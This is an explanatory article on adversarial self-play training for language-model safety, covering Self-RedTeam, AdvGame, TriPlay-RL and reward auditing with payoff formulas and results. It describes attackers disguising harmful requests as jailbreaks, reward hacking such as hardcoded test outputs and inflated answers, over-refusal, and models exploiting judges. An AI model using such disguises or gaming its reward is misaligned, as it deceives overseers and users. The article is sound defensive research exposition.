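# Attacker-defender training games between AI models for safety

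## What an attacker-defender training game is

An attacker-defender training game is a method of training AI models in which one model, the *attacker*, earns reward for causing a failure and another, the *defender*, earns reward for preventing it. Both models learn, so neither faces a fixed opponent. Researchers use these games mostly with large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, either to make an assistant harder to talk into harmful answers or to build a detector for answers that earn high marks by cheating.

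A round against an assistant starts from a *seed prompt*, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a request for a program that deletes government files and a request for one that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed. It might present the deletion program as a routine clean-up job for a systems administrator, or make the harmless request sound like espionage. The new wording must keep the seed's intent, a requirement called *faithfulness*. If the attacker turned a harmless seed into a harmful request, refusing it would not be a mistake, and the round would test nothing. The assistant sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A *judge*, which is another model or a classifier, then scores the exchange. The attacker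 wins if the assistant helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. The game includes harmless seeds because a defender that met only harmful requests could score perfectly by refusing everything.

The defender can also be a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the attacker the *hacker* and the defender the *auditor*. Suppose a prompt asks for a function and shows the tests it must pass. The hacker returns code that contains the expected outputs of those tests and computes nothing. An automatic scorer trained to imitate human preferences may still give this code a high mark. The auditor is a small classifier that reads the scorer's internal activations, the numbers the scorer computes on the way to its mark, and estimates the probability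 that the answer is genuine. The hacker gains when both the mark and the estimate are high, while the auditor gains by giving cheats a low estimate and honest answers a high one.

Users talk directly to an assistant, so they will encounter any hole in its defence, and it has to stay useful while it resists attack. It can err by helping with harm or by over-refusing. A detector instead produces a score that developers use when they train another model, so its errors are passing a cheat or marking down honest work.

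### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

Researchers describe a language model in these games as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model produces an answer by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method doesn't require examples of correct answers, so it is particularly suited to training attackers, since nobody has a complete list of the prompts that would make a given assistant fail.

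In chess the rules supply the score. For "a good answer" only people can supply it, and people are too slow to mark every answer in a training run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this with a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a model learns from their choices to give any answer a score $R_\theta(x,y)$. This score is the *proxy reward*, which stands in for what people want. The policy $\pi_\phi$ then trains to maximise

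$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R_\theta(x,y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}),$$

that is, the average proxy reward of the policy's own answers to a set of prompts, minus a *KL penalty*. The penalty is a cost for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that were improbable under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. An answer that training has made ten times as likely has a log ratio of about 2.3, so at $\beta = 0.01$, the value that Liu and colleagues use, it costs about 0.023 points of reward.

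The reward model is the weak point. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without doing what that reward was meant to measure. Beigi and colleagues define it as optimisation that raises $R_\theta(x,y)$ while lowering the true preference $R^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly. Examples include code written to pass its tests without solving the problem, sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy, and answers made longer just to score higher.

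Their figures for answer length illustrate this. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, against a reward model with no safeguard, its average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens. Its overlap with reference summaries, on a standard measure called ROUGE-L, rose only from 22.8 to 24.1. A KL penalty held the length to 261 tokens but also lost about half of that small gain in overlap. The penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including improvements. A detector that picked out only the cheats would avoid this problem, which is why training one is attractive.

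### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Each model in attacker-defender training maximises a reward, but the training is called a game because each model's best move changes whenever its opponent changes, so neither has a fixed target to optimise. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that an earlier pair of competing networks was described as a game because each player's loss depends on the other player's parameters, which it cannot control.

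In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single number describes the result for both. Liu and colleagues write the contest between attacker $\pi_A$ and defender $\pi_D$ as

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D}\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D),$$

where $V$ is the judge's average score over the attacker's prompts and the defender's answers to them. The score is $-1$ for an unsafe answer and somewhere from 0 to 1 for a safe one. The defender pushes the average up and the attacker pushes it down. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

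For example, suppose the attacker can hide a harmful request in either a piece of fiction or a foreign language, and the defender can guard against only one. If the defender guesses correctly, it scores $+1$ and the attacker scores $-1$. If it guesses wrong, the scores are reversed. If the defender always guards against fiction, the attacker switches to the foreign language. The defender then guards against that, the attacker switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Each then averages zero, and neither can do better by choosing one option more often.

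A real assistant may learn to recognise the harmful request under either disguise, and under disguises it has never seen. The hope behind these games is that a changing opponent will force it to learn this. But the endless chase is a fair picture of how developers have usually made models safe.

### Attack, then patch

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before others do. In its older form, people carry out the attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported a large exercise of this kind at the AI company Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and released 38,961 attacks for others to study. Developers can fine-tune a model on such attacks so that they no longer work.

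Language models can also write the attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual automated procedure. Developers train an attacker against the current assistant, train the assistant on the prompts the attacker found, then repeat with a new attacker until a stopping rule is met. Only one of the two models trains at a time, so the assistant always trains on a fixed set of attacks.

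Liu and colleagues object that under this arrangement, attackers overfit to obsolete weaknesses while defenders lag behind new threats. The lag matters because an outside adversary needs only one attack to work, while the people defending a model have to cover all of them, as Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*.

There is good evidence for the overfitting. Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to ask questions that would draw offensive replies from a fixed chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before this training, 3.7% of the attacker's questions succeeded. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, more than 40% succeeded, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A stronger penalty lowered the success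 rate but produced questions about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes this repetition as a general fault of attackers trained this way. To counter it, the researchers at OpenAI rewarded the attacker for differing from its own past attempts, while still keeping the target fixed.

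Liu and colleagues tested the effect of training against an opponent that also learns. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender learned as well, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Similarly, a defender that trained on a fixed set of attacks soon handled those almost perfectly but then did less well on unfamiliar tests.

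These comparisons come from researchers proposing rival methods, and attacks can still become repetitive when the opponent is learning too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained an attacker and a defender together with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several attempts at the same task relative to one another. The attacks still tended to lose variety, and two recent techniques meant to counter this did not solve the problem.

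The loop and the game also differ less sharply than the complaint suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues still freeze one model while they update the other, and swap after a set number of steps. Paulus and colleagues update both on every batch of prompts. The biggest difference is that a defence in the game stands for only a few training steps before the opponent can respond to it, whereas in the older loop it might stand for the whole of an attacker's training.

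### Where the idea comes from

The game against a detector descends from generative adversarial networks, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced as a way to generate realistic data such as images. A generator turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police. In theory, the game ends when the generator's samples match the real data and the discriminator can do no better than give every sample a probability of one half. In practice, the two networks have to stay in step, because a generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator collapses many different inputs onto the same output, much as the chatbot attacker settled on "invisible".

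Work on image classifiers supplied the other ancestor. A change to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence against this in one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

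The inner part looks for the change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that most increases the classifier's error $L$ on the true label $y$. The outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to minimise that worst-case error. The paper's best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested, but a network for small colour photographs kept only 46%. A fixed procedure computes each attack afresh, so no attacker model is trained. The set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes is defined exactly by a limit on how much any pixel's value may change. There is no such limit for deciding whether two prompts make the same request, so a game with prompts needs a judge to check that a reworded prompt keeps the original meaning.

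In 2022, Perez and colleagues combined these lines of work when they suggested training the attacking and target language models jointly, as in generative adversarial networks. Systems that do this with large language models followed from 2025, including Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues). Paulus and colleagues also keep the attacker after training to test other models. Adversarial Reward Auditing (Beigi and colleagues) applies the contest to reward models, then keeps the auditor and uses its estimate to scale the proxy reward in later training.

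| | The defender answers | The defender detects |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A model that rewrites seed prompts | A hacker that writes high-scoring answers which cheat |
| Who defends | The assistant | An auditor that estimates whether an answer is genuine |
| A win for the attacker | A harmful answer, or the refusal of a harmless request | A high proxy reward for a cheat that the auditor rates as genuine |
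| A win for the defender | A safe answer to a harmful request, or a helpful answer to a harmless one | A low estimate for a cheat and a high one for an honest answer |
| What developers keep | The assistant, and sometimes the attacker as a testing tool | The auditor, as a filter on the reward for training another model |

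## Moves, payoffs and the judge

Training reinforces whatever behavior the judge rewards, whether or not the designers meant to reward it. The rules of a round therefore determine what an assistant learns from playing defender. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam system is a good first example because its payoffs fit in a small table.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from the public dataset WildJailbreak. The attacker receives a seed and an instruction that depends on whether the seed is harmful. Both instructions tell the attacker to keep its new prompt on the seed's subject, and a safety classifier should still give the new prompt the same label as the seed.

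Both players reason in private before they act. The attacker writes its plan between one pair of markers and the finished prompt between another, and the training software passes only the prompt to the defender. If the defender could read the attacker's plan, it would not have to see through the prompt's disguise. The defender plans and answers in the same format, and neither plan reaches the judge.

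In one published example, the seed was about exploiting vulnerable people for personal gain. The attacker planned to make the idea more specific, then asked for a phishing scheme that used a fake recruitment site to target people who had lost their jobs. The defender noted in its plan that employers should not ask applicants to invest money. Its answer warned that the offer was probably a scam and listed the usual signs.

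The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters. In each round, it labels yes or no whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. It does not rate the answer's quality.

### The rewards

The defender's reward has two parts that depend on the outcome of the round. One depends only on the harmfulness of the answer:

$$R_{\text{harm}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the answer is harmless,} \\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the answer is harmful.} \end{cases}$$

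The other depends on whether the defender refused when it should have:

$$R_{\text{refusal}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one,} \\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one.} \end{cases}$$

The attacker receives the same amounts with the signs reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues then add two terms that are not. Each player earns $+r_{\text{format}}$ when the software can split its output into a plan and an answer, and $-r_{\text{format}}$ when it cannot. The attacker also earns $+r_{\text{revision}}$ when the rewritten prompt has the same label as its seed, harmful or harmless, and $-r_{\text{revision}}$ when the labels differ. This is the faithfulness term. The totals are

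$$R_D = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{D,\text{format}},$$

$$R_A = -R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{A,\text{format}} + R_{A,\text{revision}}.$$

Both players can earn the format reward in the same round, so the complete game is not strictly zero-sum. This complicates the game's safety theorem.

The next table sets $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ to 1 and leaves out the format and faithfulness terms.

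| Prompt | Answer | $R_{\text{harm}}$ | $R_{\text{refusal}}$ | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that does not refuse | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless help | +1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

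With these values, an attacker that provokes an over-refusal only draws the round. The defender still has an incentive not to over-refuse, because helping would have scored 2. The training algorithm subtracts the defender's average reward from each result before it updates the model, so a result of 0 counts against the defender if its average is higher.

A harmless answer to a harmful prompt also earns 0 unless it counts as a refusal. In the job-scam example, Liu and colleagues describe the defender's warning as a helpful refusal. If WildGuard also classed it as a refusal, the defender earned 2. If WildGuard classed it as harmless but not a refusal, the defender earned 0, the same as for refusing an innocent question. The reward therefore favours a recognisable refusal over a tactful change of subject that is just as safe.

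The paper doesn't give values for any of the four constants, although the code is public. Their overall scale would make little difference, because the algorithm also divides each player's results by their spread, but the ratios between the constants matter more. If $r_{\text{refusal}}$ were 2 and $r_{\text{harm}}$ were 1, refusing a harmless prompt would earn the defender −1. If the values were swapped, it would earn +1 out of a possible 3. So the formulas alone don't show how strongly Self-RedTeam discourages over-refusal.

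### Why half of the seeds are harmless

With the payoffs in the table, a defender that refuses everything earns 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. If half of the prompts are harmless, it averages 1, while a defender that judges every prompt correctly averages 2. With the same mix but any payoff constants, refusing everything averages $r_{\text{harm}}$ and judging correctly averages $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$. The incentive to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones therefore comes entirely from $r_{\text{refusal}}$, and it exists only if some prompts are harmless.

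The attacker has to rewrite harmless seeds too. If it disguised only the harmful ones, the defender could do well by refusing anything elaborate and answering anything plain. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the defender's prompts equally among four types: plain harmful, plain harmless, rewritten harmful and rewritten harmless. The defender then can't rely on a prompt's style or alarming vocabulary alone to decide whether to refuse.

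For harmless seeds, however, the attacker's instruction doesn't quite match its reward. Under the instruction, the attacker wins if it draws a harmful answer from the assistant and loses if the answer is harmless. A refusal counts as harmless, so it is a loss. But the reward formula gives the attacker more when the assistant refuses than when it helps. The attacker can therefore learn to provoke over-refusal only from the rewards, not from the instruction.

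Harmless seeds don't guarantee a helpful assistant either. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which others had removed the tendency to refuse. The resulting defender helped with 92% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks when it could plan privately, but only 47% when it couldn't. With Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, both versions helped with about 95%, so the effect of private planning depends on the starting model.

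The yes-or-no verdicts also don't measure quality. A curt harmless answer gets the same reward as a thorough one, so training on the game alone cut the average length of the Llama defender's answers by three quarters on a test of general chat. To counter this, the researchers mixed in ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples were the starting model's own answers to 30,000 general and harmless prompts. This restored most of the length, but the model still did somewhat worse on the chat test than before the game.

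### When the attacker changes the request

The faithfulness term exists because an attacker can win a round by changing the seed's intent. Suppose the seed is harmless, the defender helps with every request, and all the constants are 1. If the attacker writes a faithful prompt, the defender helps and wins the round. The attacker gets −2 from the outcome and +1 for faithfulness, a total of −1. If the attacker turns the seed into a harmful request, the defender helps with that too. The attacker then gets 2 from the outcome and −1 for the altered intent, a total of 1. In this case, the attacker scores higher by altering the intent unless $r_{\text{revision}}$ is greater than $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$.

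A better defender removes the attacker's incentive to change its seed. If the defender refuses harmful requests, an attacker that changes its seed gets −2 and loses another point for unfaithfulness, while a faithful attacker gets −1 at worst.

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its faithfulness fell to between 50% and 60%. That is close to the 50% an attacker would score if it ignored its seeds and always wrote something harmful, since half of the seeds are harmless. Without a faithfulness check, the trained attacker's high success rate would have looked like skill at disguising requests.

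The check is also coarse, because it compares only the harmful or harmless labels of the seed and the new prompt. An attacker given the request for a file-deleting program could write about a completely different crime and still get the reward. The attacker is instructed to stay on the subject, but no term in the reward enforces that. The attacker trained against a fixed defender kept turning unrelated seeds into prompts about disinformation campaigns, which count as faithful whenever the seed is harmful.

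A further limitation is that, because the judge labels the rewritten prompt, the game can reward the defender for complying with a well-disguised harmful request. If WildGuard classes such a request as harmless, the attacker loses the faithfulness reward and helping becomes the correct response for the defender. If WildGuard also misses the harm in the answer, the defender earns the full reward of 2. The attacker can gain only from disguises that the defender misses but WildGuard detects.

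### AdvGame and the problem of gibberish

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues keep the basic round but make the attacker and defender separate models whose payoffs are not zero-sum.

In AdvGame, the defender should *comply* with a harmless seed by giving a direct and helpful answer, and *deflect* a harmful one by offering safe information on a related subject. For the seed about exploiting vulnerable people, the defender could deflect by explaining how to recognise job scams. AdvGame gives this kind of answer the highest reward, though it may earn nothing in Self-RedTeam.

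If the attacker received the negative of the defender's reward, it would be rewarded when the defender's answers comply badly on harmless seeds and deflect badly on harmful ones. A gibberish answer does both, so the attacker could win every round with strings of words that confuse the defender, without ever obtaining anything dangerous. According to Paulus and colleagues, this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training settles far from a useful equilibrium and the defender does not become robust.

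The objection is stronger against a reversed version of AdvGame's own rewards than against Self-RedTeam. In Self-RedTeam, WildGuard would presumably class gibberish as harmless and not as a refusal. On a harmless prompt, this gives the defender 2 and the attacker −2, so confusing the assistant is the worst thing the attacker can do. On a harmful prompt, it gives both players 0, which is better for the attacker than the −2 it gets from a refusal. The attacker therefore still has some incentive to provoke gibberish, but much less than in the objection. Paulus and colleagues also don't list a zero-sum run among their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component at a time), so their case against zero-sum rewards rests on reasoning rather than a direct comparison.

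One design rewards the attacker when the assistant complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make the assistant mistake one kind of request for the other. If the assistant responds to a harmless request with gibberish, it has neither complied nor deflected, so neither player does well.

### The two preference rules

AdvGame doesn't give an answer a score. The judge sees two answers and chooses the better one. Let $s$ be the seed, $x$ and $x'$ two rewritten prompts, and $y$ and $y'$ two answers. The symbol $\succ$ means "beats". $P_{\text{comply}}(y \succ y' \mid s)$ is the probability that the judge considers $y$ the more compliant answer to the seed, and $P_{\text{deflect}}$ is the probability that it considers $y$ the better deflection. For the defender, which gives two answers to the same prompt $x$, the rule is

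$$P_{\text{def}}(y \succ y') = \begin{cases} P_{\text{comply}}(y \succ y' \mid s) & \text{if } x \text{ is faithful and } s \text{ is harmless,} \\ P_{\text{deflect}}(y \succ y' \mid s) & \text{if } x \text{ is faithful and } s \text{ is harmful,} \\ 1/2 & \text{if } x \text{ is unfaithful.} \end{cases}$$

For the attacker, the judge compares two prompts along with the answers they drew:

$$P_{\text{att}}\big((x,y) \succ (x',y')\big) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{comply}}(y \succ y' \mid s) & \text{if both are faithful and } s \text{ is harmful,} \\ P_{\text{deflect}}(y \succ y' \mid s) & \text{if both are faithful and } s \text{ is harmless,} \\ 1 & \text{if only } x \text{ is faithful,} \\ 0 & \text{if only } x' \text{ is faithful,} \\ 1/2 & \text{if neither is faithful.} \end{cases}$$

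In AdvGame, an unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one, however damaging the answer it draws. Paulus and colleagues describe this as an infinitely negative reward. Self-RedTeam's penalty is finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. AdvGame's veto prevents this, but only as reliably as the judge can recognise a change of intent. When both prompts are unfaithful, the winner is chosen at random, which on average has no net effect on the attacker's training. The choice between the defender's answers to an unfaithful prompt is also random, because the seed no longer shows what a correct answer would be.

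The judge's task is also easier in AdvGame than in Self-RedTeam, where WildGuard must decide whether a disguised prompt is harmful. In AdvGame, the dataset already labels the seed as harmful or harmless, and the judge evaluates the answers against the undisguised seed. A clever disguise could still mislead the judge about whether the prompt is faithful to the seed, but once the prompt passes that check, the disguise doesn't affect what counts as a good answer.

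### Comparing two answers

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, which gives the defender two comparisons to learn from. The judge then compares the two prompts, using only the defender's better answer to each. A prompt gets no credit for a bad answer if the defender did better on its other attempt, so the attacker has to find prompts that reliably lead to bad answers.

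Training uses these choices directly, through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It assumes that behind each choice lies a hidden reward $R$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that is better by 2 units wins about 88% of the time. DPO never computes $R$. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ to the prompt $x$, it adjusts the defender $\pi$ to reduce

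$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$, set to 0.1, plays the same part as the constant in a KL penalty. The expression falls when the winner has become more probable, relative to the reference model, than the loser has. The attacker trains on the same expression, with prompts in place of answers.

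Paulus and colleagues give two reasons for comparing answers instead of scoring them. First, earlier work found that language models are poor at giving an answer an exact score but better at choosing between two. Second, scores are open to reward hacking. Nobody has a true scale of harmfulness to check them against, and a judge may be strict on one subject and lenient on another, which a model in training can exploit. A comparison only requires the judge to put the two answers in the right order.

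One experiment replaced the side-by-side judge with one that scored each answer separately, and kept the rest of the method. The answer with the higher score won, so the defender still learned from pairs, and the only difference was whether the judge saw both answers together. A Qwen2.5-7B defender trained with side-by-side comparisons gave harmful answers to 8.5% of disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 30.8% for one trained with separate scores. Separate scoring also lowered a measure of general helpfulness from 61.3 to 56.3.

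During training, by contrast, both players appeared to earn higher rewards under the separate scores. Different judges produced the two sets of rewards, so the researchers warn against comparing them directly. But they interpret the high training rewards, together with worse results on outside tests, as a sign of reward hacking. They allow that a better-designed scoring judge might close some of the gap.

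Comparisons also have a drawback, because the judge must choose a winner even when both answers are harmful. The defender then learns to prefer the less harmful answer, with no signal that both were unacceptable. The −2 in Self-RedTeam's table does provide that signal. With comparisons, a defender may still improve gradually towards safe answers over many rounds, as long as safe answers turn up often enough to win.

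### A judge that learns with the players

The judges in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame stay fixed while the players learn. A fixed judge makes the same mistakes throughout, and the players have thousands of rounds to find them. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore train the judge too. They argue that a fixed judge cannot stay reliable for long when so much depends on context.

The attacker, defender and judge start as separate copies of the same Qwen3 model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The attacker trains for 200 steps, then the defender for 50, then the judge for 50, and the cycle repeats. The seeds come from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard set for testing attacks, each paired with nine examples of how to disguise a request, for a total of 1,800 combinations.

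None of these seeds is harmless. Tan and colleagues discourage blanket refusal through the payoffs instead. The judge puts each answer in one of three classes, and the defender earns

$$R_D = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for an answer that carries a safety risk,} \\ \phantom{-}0 & \text{for a plain refusal,} \\ +1 & \text{for a safe answer that offers useful guidance.} \end{cases}$$

A defender that refuses everything scores 0 in every round and must offer something useful to do better. This rewards the same behaviour as AdvGame's deflection. But the defender never receives a harmless request during the game, so it has no chance to learn that some requests that sound alarming deserve a direct answer. Paulus and colleagues give the example of a question about how to kill a Linux process, which calls for a command rather than safety guidance. Tan and colleagues found that reasoning, mathematics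 and coding scores stayed close to those of the starting models, but they report no test of over-refusal.

The attacker's reward has three components:

$$R_A = \sum_i w_i R_i + R_{\text{sem}} - P_{\text{div}}.$$

The sum covers the attacker's success against the defender and against several models outside the game, each with a weight $w_i$. The attacker receives $R_{\text{sem}}$ only if a language model classifies the rewritten prompt as keeping the original's core meaning and goal. This check is stricter than Self-RedTeam's, which requires only the label to match. The penalty $P_{\text{div}}$ increases as the prompt becomes more similar to earlier successful attacks in wording or meaning.

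In another example, Tan and colleagues trained an attacker without these safeguards, using no diversity penalty and keeping the defender and judge frozen. The attacker settled on a few fixed templates and scored 0.004 for diversity, compared with 0.588 for the full system. Its templates succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model but less than 3% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. The full system succeeded 85.4% of the time against the weak model and 6.6% of the time against Llama.

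### What training the judge changed

TriPlay-RL trains its judge on prompts and answers from earlier rounds to predict labels assigned by a panel of other models. Several safety models vote on whether an answer is safe, then other models decide whether a safe answer is a plain refusal or useful guidance. The judge's reward doesn't depend on which player wins, since tying it to either player's success would reward the judge for favouring that player. But the panel does not learn from the game, so TriPlay-RL still depends indirectly on fixed judges, and the trained judge will tend to copy any error that most of them share.

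Tan and colleagues tested the judges on 3,000 labelled answers. Training raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 56.2%, the middle one's from 54.9% to 64.3%, and the largest one's from 97.0% to 98.2%. Random guessing among three equally common classes would score 33%. Even after training, the two smaller judges misclassified more than a third of the answers. The gap between the middle and largest models is odd, since they belong to the same family and the largest is less than twice the size of the middle one. The researchers do not explain it.

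The experiments don't show whether better judging led to a better defender. Defenders of all three sizes gave harmful answers less often after training. For the largest, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, fell from 31.5% to 4.6% over ten cycles. But no experiment kept the judge frozen while the attacker and defender continued to train. The run without the full cycle froze both the defender and the judge, and measured only the attacker. The largest model's judge was already right 97% of the time, so it's hard to credit much of that model's improvement to better judging.

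Tan and colleagues also present the trained judge as strongly resistant to reward hacking, but they do not test this directly. They acknowledge that judging errors may grow over successive cycles. A mistaken verdict changes what the players learn, and the judge then trains on the examples they produce next. The panel's labels could interrupt this process, but only where they are correct.

### Whether the training judge also graded the results

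If the same judge both trains and grades a defender, a good grade may mean that the defender has become safe or that it has learned what the judge misses. The three systems avoid this problem to different degrees.

| System | Judge during training | Judge in the final tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | Mainly WildGuard's companion test suite; later GPT-4o, in tests by Paulus and colleagues |
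| AdvGame | Llama-3.3-70B with refusals removed, or Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o for safety; HarmBench's standard judge for the attacker |
| TriPlay-RL | A Qwen3 model that trains during the game | GPT-5.2 for the attacker; not named for the defender |

Training and grading are most closely connected in Self-RedTeam, because Liu and colleagues took their judge and their main safety tests from the same project. They also classified only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so any harm after that point did not count.

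Paulus and colleagues, a rival team, ran the best independent check. They tested Self-RedTeam's published Qwen2.5-7B model with GPT-4o as the judge. On disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the original model gave harmful answers 69.6% of the time and the trained one 41.1%. Liu and colleagues had reported 86.4% for the original and 48.9% for their recommended version of the method. The two teams measured different rates, but in both cases training cut the rate by about two fifths. Self-RedTeam's improvement on this test is therefore unlikely to consist mostly of tricks that work only on WildGuard.

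AdvGame's results have a similar safeguard because GPT-4o took no part in the training, but as a language model it may share some blind spots with the Llama and Qwen judges. TriPlay-RL is harder to assess. GPT-5.2 graded its attacker independently, but Tan and colleagues do not say which model decided whether the defender's answers were harmful. If that model was the trained judge or a member of the panel, the fall in harmful answers would be weaker evidence than it appears.

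## What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for training an attacker and a defender against each other. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the two reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can score higher by changing only its own behavior, the defender would answer every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker had never sent. The proof rests on assumptions that the actual training only partly meets.

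### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to the basic zero-sum game, in which the attacker may send any prompt and there are no seeds, faithfulness checks or format rewards. The judge's score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The proof also assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 for every prompt, because it is safe but unhelpful.

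As before, $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ is the defender's average reward. If $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, the theorem guarantees that

$$r\big(x, \pi_D^*(x)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. A defender that refuses everything averages 0 against any attacker. At an equilibrium the defender cannot gain by switching to this policy, so $V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \ge 0$.
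2. Suppose that some prompt $x_0$ draws an unsafe answer from the equilibrium defender. An attacker that sent only $x_0$ would hold the defender to −1.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching to $x_0$, so it must already hold the defender to −1. This contradicts step 1, so no such prompt exists.

Liu and colleagues use the theorem to argue for training both models together, since holding either one fixed would prevent the game from reaching an equilibrium. But the proof applies to an equilibrium however the models reach it, so it does not support one training schedule over another.

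The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models sample their answers, so the reward for a prompt becomes an average, which can be good even when some answers are unsafe. Suppose that safe answers to a certain prompt earn 1, unsafe answers earn -1, and the defender answers unsafely one time in ten, for an average of 0.8. If the defender can earn no more than 0 on another prompt, the attacker has no reason to send this one. The unsafe answers then don't reduce the defender's reward, and the pair can still be an equilibrium. On a prompt where no answer earns more than 0, any chance of an unsafe answer makes the average negative, so the theorem does rule out unsafe answers there.

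### A defender that refuses everything

A safe defender may still be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender that always refuses can also be part of an equilibrium. A game with two prompts and three possible defenders shows why. The numbers are the defender's reward, and the attacker gets the negative of each.

| | Always refuses | Discriminates | Always answers |
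|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker sends the harmful prompt and the defender always refuses. The defender scores 0. It would also score 0 by discriminating and −1 by always answering, so it can't raise its score by changing strategy. The attacker can't gain by switching prompts either, because this defender scores 0 on both. These two strategies are therefore an equilibrium.

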